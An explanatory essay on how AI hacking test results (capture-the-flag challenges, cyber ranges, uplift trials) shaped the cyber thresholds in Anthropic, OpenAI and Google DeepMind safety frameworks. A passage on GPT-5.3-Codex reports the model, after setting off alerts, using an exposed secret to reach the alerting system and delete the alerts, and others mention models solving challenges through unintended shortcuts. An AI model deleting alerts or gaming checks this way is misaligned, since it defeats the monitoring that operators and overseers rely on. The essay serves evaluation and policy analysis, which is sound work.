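# How AI hacking test results changed the cyber thresholds of frontier safety frameworks

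## What a cyber threshold is and how AI hacking ability is tested

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that has them. Anthropic (2023) published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The level of ability that triggers the safeguards is called a capability threshold, and a cyber threshold is a capability threshold for hacking.

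These thresholds use a few terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is working code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no fix exists. An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a fix that some users have not installed. A hardened target is a system with current defences switched on and no deliberately planted weakness. Exploits for hardened targets are scarce, so the most serious thresholds tend to mention them.

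### From threat model to safeguard

A framework decision starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack what, how, and with how much harm. Anthropic planned to write the threat model first, then define which improvement in ability would raise the risk too far, and then look for something measurable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies, advises developers in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers now get stuck. A model that excels at a step anyone can do gives attackers little uplift, meaning help beyond what they could manage without it.

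The developer derives a threshold from the threat model and nearly always states it in words. Computing power would be easier to measure, but it is only loosely related to danger, and nobody can yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe well enough to use that as the trigger. By January 2026 most members of the Frontier Model Forum had settled on variations of two ideas: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. There is no agreed measure of "significantly", and the Forum concedes that developers must use their judgement.

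Developers test for a capability threshold indirectly. They can't let an amateur use the model to attack a real power grid, so they give the model tasks that such an attack would require. Many developers also set an alert threshold, a lower test score that warns them when a model is getting close to the capability threshold. People appointed by the developer review the evidence and decide whether the model has reached the capability threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, which can be tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), limits on what users can get from the model, or a delay. The developer usually publishes a summary of the tests and the decision in a system card, which some companies call a model card.

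### The first published thresholds

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no separate threshold for hacking, but it gave "cyber threats" as one example of misuse. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promised to pause training if a model approached ASL-3 before the security measures were ready. It also promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until experts, including cybersecurity experts, had tried and failed to get it to help cause a catastrophe.

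Six months later, in March 2024, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* described a numerical cyber test. It used six classes of expert tasks in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The model would pass if it succeeded at least once in five attempts in at least two classes, and if security researchers also judged that the successful runs showed a professional's intuition. Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one of the discovery tasks. The advisers read the transcripts and were not worried, because the model had needed substantial hints and the test assumed an attacker who had already reached the difficult last step. They ruled that the model had not passed. That seems reasonable, but an outsider who saw only the 30% score could not have predicted it.

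OpenAI's December 2023 text was far more specific. It graded hacking risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model was Medium if it made skilled operators markedly more productive, for example by saving more than half their time on key tasks. It was High if, equipped with tools, it could develop proofs of concept for "high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention", or if it could carry out a whole operation given a detailed strategy. It was Critical if it could find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels, across all software projects", or if it could devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a stated goal. Read literally, the first Critical condition is nearly impossible to meet, because a model that failed on even one software project would not qualify.

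OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards. It committed to deploying a model only if its score after safeguards was Medium or below, and to developing it further only if that score was High or below. If a model scored High before safeguards, the company also had to strengthen its security against theft. Limiting release to trusted parties could count towards lowering the score. A Preparedness team ran the tests and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed them. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, with or without the group's participation, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI called the levels "speculative", and in April 2025 it reduced them to two, High and Critical, and reworded both.

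Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. Version 1.0 of its framework had two for hacking. A model reached "cyber autonomy level 1" if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. Google reasoned that people of modest skill can already carry out such attacks, but that automation would make them cheap and allow them at scale. A model reached "cyber enablement level 1" if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as ones that disrupt critical national infrastructure. Later versions changed these definitions.

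Google DeepMind planned to act before a model reached a CCL. It aimed to run "early warning evaluations" after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) and every three months of further training. If a model passed them, the company would make a response plan. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add measures such as a more precise test. The company listed five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards, but put off deciding which ones a cyber CCL required. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, three of its staff, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), acknowledged the trade-off behind that delay, since stronger safeguards may slow innovation and reduce access.

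The October revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) listed "Cyber Operations" as an ability for continuing assessment, with no threshold or required safeguards. Anthropic thought stricter safeguards might be unnecessary because defenders could use the same abilities. It saw no clear reason to expect a similar benefit to defence for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and set a firm threshold for them. At the end of 2024, a hacking score could therefore oblige OpenAI to hold back a model, while Anthropic would only use the same score in an assessment.

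### What each kind of test leaves out

The simplest tests are knowledge questions. For example, a model might have to identify the type of flaw in a few lines of database code. These tests are easy to run, and their results are easy to compare across models, but a model can name a flaw without being able to exploit it. The tests also become less useful over time. Some models' training data includes the questions, and once most models score near the top, known as saturation, the test can no longer distinguish between them.

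A capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, tests whether an AI agent, a model that runs in a loop with software tools, can carry out a hack. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a file that only an administrator should be able to read on a small web server, and the agent proves that it broke in by reporting the string. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, used 70 short, narrow hacking tasks of this kind. The easiest suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the eight hardest suited people with ten years or more in the field.

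A CTF leaves out several parts of a real attack. The agent knows that a weakness exists and what counts as success, and nobody is watching the server. Agents also already score close to the maximum on many CTFs. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused a set of challenges from an earlier study at the research organisation RAND. In the RAND study, people with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges. In April 2026, the coding agent Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

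The earlier RAND study was an uplift trial, which compares people who have AI help with people who do not. Such trials are the most direct test of a threshold about amateurs, and this one found no statistically significant uplift. The retest shows how quickly such a finding can become outdated, though it measured an agent working almost alone and did not repeat the trial with human participants.

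Tests of known flaws use real software. An agent might receive a description of an old memory error and a copy of the affected program, and have to write an input that makes the program crash. But someone else has already found the flaw and told the agent where it is. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information helps, using 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. At the hardest setting, agents received only the application's address. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working through the company's coding agent Codex, exploited 16.1% of the vulnerabilities at that setting and 33.0% when given hints about the flaws' location and type.

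A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must complete an attack of many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, and the range has no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off an alarm. When a model first completed the range, in 2026, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks to which it already had access.

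It is still unclear how much harder a defended network would be to attack. Liu and colleagues put decoy machines and host defences into some of their ranges. The agents touched the decoys and left warning signs, but they sometimes got past the defences. When AISI ran agents on a copy of its own cloud systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their actions. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tests the question directly by running an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders.

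The last kind of test is zero-day research on real software. The agent gets the source code of a widely used program and looks for a flaw that nobody has reported, and the maintainers confirm the find. Success is strong evidence of ability, because training data cannot contain an answer that nobody knew. An agent tested by Liu and colleagues accidentally found an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation tool that was not among the benchmark's targets. But testers cannot count all the flaws an agent misses, and an attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working attack. OpenAI left vulnerability discovery out of its lowest level in 2023, reasoning that the harm comes from building an exploit and using it on someone.

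Because every test omits something, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to base their decisions on the combined evidence of several tests. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### Attempts, budgets and the meaning of a zero

A score also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of failing five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 67%. Two system cards could therefore correctly report 20% and 67% for the same model on the same task, if one measures success on a single attempt and the other measures success in at least one of five.

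| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% |

The calculation holds for a single task. An average of 20% over many tasks might mean that the agent always solves a fifth of them and never solves the rest, in which case repeated attempts add nothing. The figure that matters also depends on the attacker's situation. Someone searching for flaws in a downloaded program can try a thousand times unnoticed, while an intruder in a monitored network may get only one attempt.

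Token budget has a similar effect. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing company Irregular gave agents much larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggested that a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, enough to move it across a threshold. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 23% at the smaller budget and 83% at the larger one. The larger budget would not be expensive for an attacker, since the average run cost around $10.

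This makes it easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One verified success shows that a model can do a task. A failure might mean that the model lacks the ability, that it had too few attempts, too small a budget or poor tools, or that its safety training made it refuse. Even a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten attempts in a row about one time in twenty. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it was not possible "to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

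Anthropic allowed for this with generous pass rules. In its 2023 tests of whether a model could operate and copy itself without human help, one success in ten tries counted as a pass, because a model that succeeds a tenth of the time can probably be improved. Even so, the table shows that such a model would fail all ten tries about a third of the time. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a policy institute's comparison of company policies with government guidance, objected that such a pass rate is hard to translate into a quantity of risk to society.

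Another answer is to reverse the burden of proof. In 2024 Anthropic committed to treating a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In a precautionary rating like this, the developer applies the safeguards because its testers cannot rule the ability out. The rule did not cover hacking at the time, because Anthropic had not set a threshold for it.

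### The same skill on both sides

Defenders and attackers both have to find a vulnerability before they can fix or exploit it. Security staff also write exploits, to learn whether a flaw in their own systems is dangerous enough to fix at once. People in the field call such work dual use, and a request for help with it often looks the same whoever sends it. When AISI ran several models against the copy of its own cloud systems, each found something worth patching, which a model that refused all such work would have missed.

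Sperisen and colleagues point out that a CTF score does not measure how much the same agent helps defenders, so a high score alone does not establish whether attackers or defenders gain more. Refusal also protects less when attackers can turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Blocking an ability in a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few months, and they cannot use that time well if the block also applies to them.

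Developers have responded with trusted access, which gives vetted defenders hacking-related abilities that stay blocked for everyone else. Anthropic outlined a similar approach in 2023 for vetted users in fields such as biology. Vetting is difficult because credentials can be false and people change jobs. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements and so lose access to tools they need.

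## Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts

Google DeepMind assesses its models at intervals, so a model could pass a Critical Capability Level (CCL) between two assessments without anyone noticing. Google sets alert thresholds to prevent this. A model that passes an alert threshold is close enough to the CCL that it might reach it before the next assessment. Since 2025, at least four Gemini models have passed the alert threshold for hacking. Each time, Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL.

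### The gap between the alert and the CCL

In 2024 Google scheduled one round of testing for every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. It planned tests that a model would pass while still one such interval away from the CCL, so a model that failed them could not reach the CCL before the next round. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponded to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

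This argument depends on Google predicting how much hacking ability one more interval would add, with no model at the CCL to check the prediction against. Google dropped both figures from version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025, so outsiders can no longer work out how wide the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL should be. Since then, Google has said only that it may test more often, or adjust the alert, if fast progress makes the safety buffer too small. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than CCLs and allows them to draw on expert assessments as well as scores.

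When a model passes the alert threshold, Google's staff, with outside experts if needed, judge how close it is to the CCL and write a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If they cannot rule out that the model has reached the CCL, Google gives it a precautionary rating and applies safeguards accordingly. Before the external release of a model that has reached the CCL, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it.

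### Pricing an attack stage by stage

To judge how close a model is to a cyber threshold, Google needs to estimate how much the model would help an attacker. Google DeepMind (2025) published a method for this in April 2025, based on the concern that AI could lower the cost of attacks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied it.

Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage, data theft, worms and attacks on critical infrastructure. It divided each attack into seven stages:

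1. reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target
2. weaponisation, or preparing the malicious code
3. delivery of that code to the target
4. exploitation of a vulnerability
5. installation of software that keeps the attacker's access open
6. command and control, or directing that software from outside
7. the final action, such as stealing or destroying data

For each case, one or two experts estimated what each stage had cost the attacker. Google then estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate.

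How much an AI model saves an attacker depends on which stages of the attack it makes cheaper. Suppose a hypothetical attack costs $1 million, including $50,000 for reconnaissance and $600,000 for weaponisation. A model that does all the reconnaissance for free saves the attacker 5%, while one that does half the weaponisation for free saves 30%. In general, if stage *i* accounts for a share *sᵢ* of the original cost and AI removes a fraction *aᵢ* of that stage's cost, the share of the original cost that remains is the sum of *sᵢ*(1 − *aᵢ*) over all the stages.

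The same calculation shows how demanding Google's threshold was for most of 2025. It required a tenfold reduction in cost, so the remaining cost could be at most 10% of the original. If AI eliminated the cost of every stage except one that made up 15% of the total, the attack would be less than seven times cheaper. Better scores on tests of the other stages would not change that result.

The calculation relies on only one or two experts per attack, and on attacks from the past 15 years, which may be a poor guide to what people will attempt once AI makes some stages nearly effortless. An attacker could also redesign an operation to avoid the stage where AI helps least.

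Google turned the method into a set of tests called the "key skills" benchmark. It covers reconnaissance, building hacking tools, using existing tools, and operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack). Google developed the original 50 capture-the-flag challenges with an outside company. Twelve are "hard", at the level of an experienced professional, and each tests one bottleneck task, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability.

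### The results from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

The key skills benchmark was at first one of several tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a non-profit's review of developers' testing, describes Google's earlier, separate CCLs for autonomy and uplift. Google mainly used three collections of capture-the-flag challenges, at undergraduate, graduate and professional level, to test autonomy, and it used challenges from the key skills benchmark to test uplift.

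Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for uplift. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card Google published on 1 August 2025, reached it too. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Google reviewed the results and "confirmed that the CCL was not met".

In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 challenges. On two of the 11, the model had found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both the intended way, and counted them. The scoring was also generous because Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts at a challenge would have had about an even chance of getting credit for it.

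The rise from 6 to 11 is probably not all due to the model. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps per attempt and extra tools, including a custom web search and a tool for reading long files, so it warned against a strict comparison. It also listed "increased attempt budgets" among the advantages, but it reported 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than Gemini 3 Pro had. Google said it would rather measure new models accurately than keep the test the same for old ones. That is the right priority for a safety decision, though it makes the trend harder to interpret.

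Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the old set, so the set was close to saturation. Google had expected this and had prepared 13 harder challenges with the same outside company. Each simulates a whole attack, in which the agent might have to scout a network, exploit a vulnerability, map the machines behind it and then exploit a second one. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which showed that it still failed at linking the steps together. Google cited this result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

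If Google allowed 75 attempts at each new challenge too, Gemini 3 Pro's failure to solve any of the 13 is good evidence that it could seldom complete such an attack alone. A model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would have about a one in twenty chance of failing all 75 attempts at a given challenge, but it would be very unlikely to fail all 13 challenges.

But the CCL is about uplift, and a human attacker can link the steps and use the model only for the expensive ones. Google wrote that "full or partial automation" of the key skills could make attacks cheaper. A count of complete attacks is weak evidence about partial automation, and Google called the results preliminary and did not report how far the model got on each challenge. It also did not estimate how much Gemini 3 Pro would reduce an attacker's costs, although it described such an estimate as the overall aim of the tests.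 Outside testers found the model faster than people at certain tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but weaker on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Google's next assessment had the same outcome. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the model reached the alert threshold but not the level of uplift that the CCL requires.

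Google changed how it released its models with Gemini 4. In October 2026, it gave Gemini 4 Argon first to selected cyber defenders through a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. On 28 October, it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) called the company's strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Carbon also went to vetted defenders first, and it scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a vulnerability benchmark (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

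Neither fact shows whether a model has reached the CCL. SEC-bench Pro is a different test from the key skills benchmark, so 88.2% cannot be compared with 11 out of 12. Google also applies safeguards to models below the CCL, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro, so a restricted release could be a precaution.

### How the cyber wording changed

While the models were improving, Google rewrote the CCL they were measured against.

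| Version | What a model must be able to do | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Autonomy: fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations. Enablement: let an amateur carry out severe attacks | None assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Autonomy: drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations. Uplift: make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper overall | Level 2 |
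| 3.0 (September 2025) | Uplift: help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Level 2 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Same as 3.0 | Level 2+ |

The security levels come from a RAND scale for protecting model weights. Google added level "2+", which has extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends no higher level for hacking because automated defence may also improve and stronger security would slow innovation.

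Version 2.0 shifted Google's concern from amateurs to "fairly well-resourced threat actors" who could already attack governments and infrastructure and might do so more often if it cost less. The tenfold figure gave the company a change it could calculate, relative to the AI tools of 2024.

In version 3.0, Google removed the tenfold figure and moved the baseline to a world without generative AI. The new baseline makes the CCL easier to reach, because help that models already gave in 2024 now counts as uplift. The requirement of severe harm makes it harder to reach, but Google put no number on "severe", so it is hard to tell whether the CCL is easier or harder to reach overall. Harm is a better criterion than cost, since a cheaper attack matters only if somebody carries it out. But an outsider could at least have disputed an estimate of a tenfold saving.

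Version 3.0 also dropped the autonomy level. A model that cut the cost of thousands of small attacks on poorly defended organisations to almost nothing would have met the 2.0 definition. Under 3.0, it meets the cyber threshold only if its help with high-impact attacks adds severe harm.

Google also changed its commitment to pause. In version 1.0, it promised to pause or add other measures if safeguards were not ready. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no such clause, although a model at the CCL still needs an approved safety case before external release. From 3.0 onwards, Google can also consider in that decision whether another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards.

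Google has explained only some of these changes. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) attributes version 2.0 to work with outside experts and experience applying the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. It gives reasons for the new security levels and the safety-case procedure, but not for the new cyber definitions. For version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its CCLs to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. They mentioned lessons from earlier versions but no test result, and they did not discuss the missing autonomy level or the tenfold figure.

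There is no evidence that Google rewrote the cyber CCL to keep a model below it, although the timing invites suspicion because version 3.0 came out less than two months after the Deep Think model card. Google had already found the Gemini 2.5 models to be below the earlier CCL, and it says the new definition came from a general effort to focus on severe harm. It does link the changes in its tests to its models' growing abilities. It built the 13 harder challenges because it expected models to outgrow the old ones, and it retired its other cyber tests because they added little to the key skills benchmark.

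### Repeated alerts

Google responded to the alerts with mitigations while continuing to release models that reached the alert threshold. When Gemini 3 Pro also reached it, Google said that the model was still below the CCL and added, "We will continue to deploy mitigations in this domain". It trained the model to refuse concrete help with attacks, filtered requests, and had internal and external teams try to get around the safeguards. The model could still analyse publicly known vulnerabilities and discuss defensive coding.

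This answer is reasonable but incomplete. An alert has to come early to be useful, and a model line that keeps improving will stay above the alert threshold until it reaches the CCL, so repeated alerts are to be expected. Google also had harder tests ready when it needed them.

The alert gives no new information after the first time a model reaches it. Google reported that two models had reached the alert threshold: Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved half the hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro, which solved nearly all of them. The framework does not require a stronger response to later alerts, and Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro included no new alert for the 13 harder challenges, where a rising score would now be most informative.

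Version 3.1 makes repeated alerts easier to deal with by letting Google update the alert threshold as part of its response plan, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. In version 3.0, the corresponding response was to add further assessments. A higher threshold could make alerts more informative, because passing it would again mean that something had changed. But raising it would also end a run of alerts without any new safeguard, and outsiders could judge the change only if Google published the old and new values.

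Something similar has already happened with the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the threshold under the revised framework, which Google called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", but Google kept its safeguards in place. The hacking alert remained active after the same revision.

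Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and cover significant but less than severe harm. Unlike an alert, a TCL itself requires Google to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before releasing the model externally. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, praised TCLs for starting risk management before a danger becomes severe.

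A TCL for hacking would answer much of the objection, because a model between the two levels would have to meet a defined requirement. Google created TCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment, but none for hacking, the only area where it had reported Gemini 3 Pro above an alert. It said it may add more TCLs as its threat modelling develops. Six months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model against TCLs for those weapons and for loss of control, but its cybersecurity chapter assessed it only against the CCL.

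## OpenAI's High rating, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex

Google found each of its models to be below its cyber threshold, but on 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming, as past the High threshold without definitive evidence that it was. High is the lower of the two levels OpenAI kept when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at High, and must halt development at Critical, the higher level, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

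### Three descriptions of High

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The text gives two ways to qualify, and either is enough:

- The model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".
- The model automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

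One such bottleneck is skilled labour. An attacker who needs a week of an expert's time for each victim cannot attack thousands of organisations. OpenAI was concerned that a model could remove that limit and multiply the number of attacks of existing kinds.

The 2023 version set High at developing "high-value exploits against hardened targets" without human intervention, or carrying out a whole operation from a detailed strategy. The 2025 version lowered the difficulty by changing "hardened" to "reasonably hardened" and dropping "high-value", but it added a requirement about scale. A model that produced one brilliant exploit could have been rated High in 2023, whereas in 2025 it would also have to remove a bottleneck to running many attacks. This is why consistency later decided the rating of GPT-5.2-Codex.

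OpenAI also changed what a High rating leads to. It dropped its 2023 plan to score each model again after adding safeguards, now calling that plan flawed, and decided to assess each safeguard separately. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the new text, welcomed the change because a model can refuse a plain request but comply when a user keeps trying. However, it called the High threshold for hacking vague and warned that AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work.

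In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) described a High model differently, as one that meets either of two criteria. It can write "working zero-day remote exploits" for systems with good defences, or it can give meaningful help with elaborate, hard-to-detect intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The exploit criterion is stricter than the April text, which doesn't require the vulnerability to be unknown or the exploit to be remote. The intrusion criterion is looser, because it requires only assistance where the April text requires automation, and it would have answered the commentary's objection. An outsider predicting a borderline model's rating in January 2026 would have had two definitions to choose from. OpenAI went back to the April wording when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex the following month.

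Under the April text, a High rating requires OpenAI to protect the model's weights to a stated security standard, guard against misuse before external release, and help improve cyberdefence. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, before it deploys the model on a large scale inside the company.

### The tests and their scores

OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. It matched each skill with a test.

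OpenAI tested the model on exploits using professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Each challenge required the model to chain at least two steps, and OpenAI counted it as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

To test consistency, OpenAI used CVE-Bench, a public set of known vulnerabilities in real web applications. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges and gave the model neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. For this benchmark, OpenAI reported the success rate of single attempts, measured over three attempts per challenge.

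OpenAI used its own cyber range to test whether models could carry out whole attacks. The range grew from 2 scenarios in April 2025 to 15 in February 2026. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials.

| Model | CTF | CVE-Bench | Range: 11 older scenarios | Range: 4 newer scenarios | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 27% | – | – | – | Below High |
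| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 76% | – | 9 | 0 | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | Above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 87% | 8 | 0 | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 10 | 2 | Treated as High |

The CTF score nearly tripled in three months, but OpenAI still placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and on 10 December it announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Eight days later it released GPT-5.2-Codex, which it also placed below High.

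OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) gives inconsistent performance as the reason. GPT-5.2-Codex was OpenAI's best model yet at CTFs, partly thanks to compaction, which lets a model keep working coherently on a task that involves more text than it can hold at once. But it still made mistakes on CVE-Bench, and OpenAI considered even occasional mistakes incompatible with attacks at scale if they kept recurring.

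Seven weeks later GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no change on the CTFs and a rise from 87% to 90% on CVE-Bench. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, that rise amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. OpenAI called the two models comparable on CVE-Bench, yet it tested the skill in which GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High.

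The cyber range gives better evidence of a real change. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and attack the server. Earlier models had succeeded only when testers supplied key technical details, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. In another scenario, it kept control of a machine over an unreliable connection, which takes repeated probing. The comparison with GPT-5.2-Codex, if anything, understates the improvement, because the older model had passed one of its eight scenarios through an unintended route that OpenAI then closed.

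GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios. One required it to avoid an intrusion detection system. It set off too many alerts and was stopped, then found a secret that the testers had accidentally exposed, used it to reach the alerting system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar things without success, so OpenAI recorded a failure. The attempt before the fix may be a better measure of what the model could do to a carelessly run network.

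The range is a weak measure of consistency, however. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials, so a model with a 5% chance of success per trial would pass about 56% of the time. Most of the scenarios also lacked the defences and everyday clutter of a real network.

Outside testing was less clear. The security company Irregular compared three OpenAI models on its own challenges:

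| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model that OpenAI had not rated High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. Irregular ran the newest model with different software from the other two, so the comparison is rough. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks with realistic constraints. These results are consistent with OpenAI's range, and they help explain why the company would not say the model had definitely reached High.

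### How the scores became a rating

OpenAI treated strong results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could rule out High for a model that fell short on any one of them. A model that passed all three might still be unable to run a large operation against hardened targets, because none of the tests included one.

This rule is stricter than the framework's definition, under which a model is High if it automates whole operations *or* the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. OpenAI's tests required the model to be good at both, and to be consistent. OpenAI justified this by its finding that past incidents of either kind had needed all three skills. But human attackers carried out those incidents, and an attacker with a model that excelled at finding vulnerabilities could supply the other skills personally.

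After GPT-5.3-Codex passed the hacking tests, OpenAI had no test left that could show the model was below High. The company wrote that it could not "rule out the possibility" that the model was High, so it applied the safeguards for that rating. Under this precautionary approach, anyone who wanted to release the model without those safeguards would have to show that it was not High.

The reasoning depends on the harm each kind of error would cause. If the rating is a false alarm, OpenAI has spent money on unnecessary monitoring, and legitimate security workers have had requests blocked or delayed. If OpenAI fails to rate a model High when it should, attackers can use it to automate intrusions under weaker controls. OpenAI can later withdraw the model if it runs on the company's own servers, but that won't reverse intrusions that have already happened.

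Suppose *p* is the probability that the model is really High, *H* the harm it would then do without the safeguards, *e* the fraction of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth applying if *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *C*. As an invented example, suppose the harm would be 20 times the cost. Then *p* has to be above 5% if the safeguards would prevent all the harm, and above 10% if they would prevent only half. This is why OpenAI didn't need to think the model was probably High to justify the safeguards, and why a precautionary rating is worth less when the safeguards are weak.

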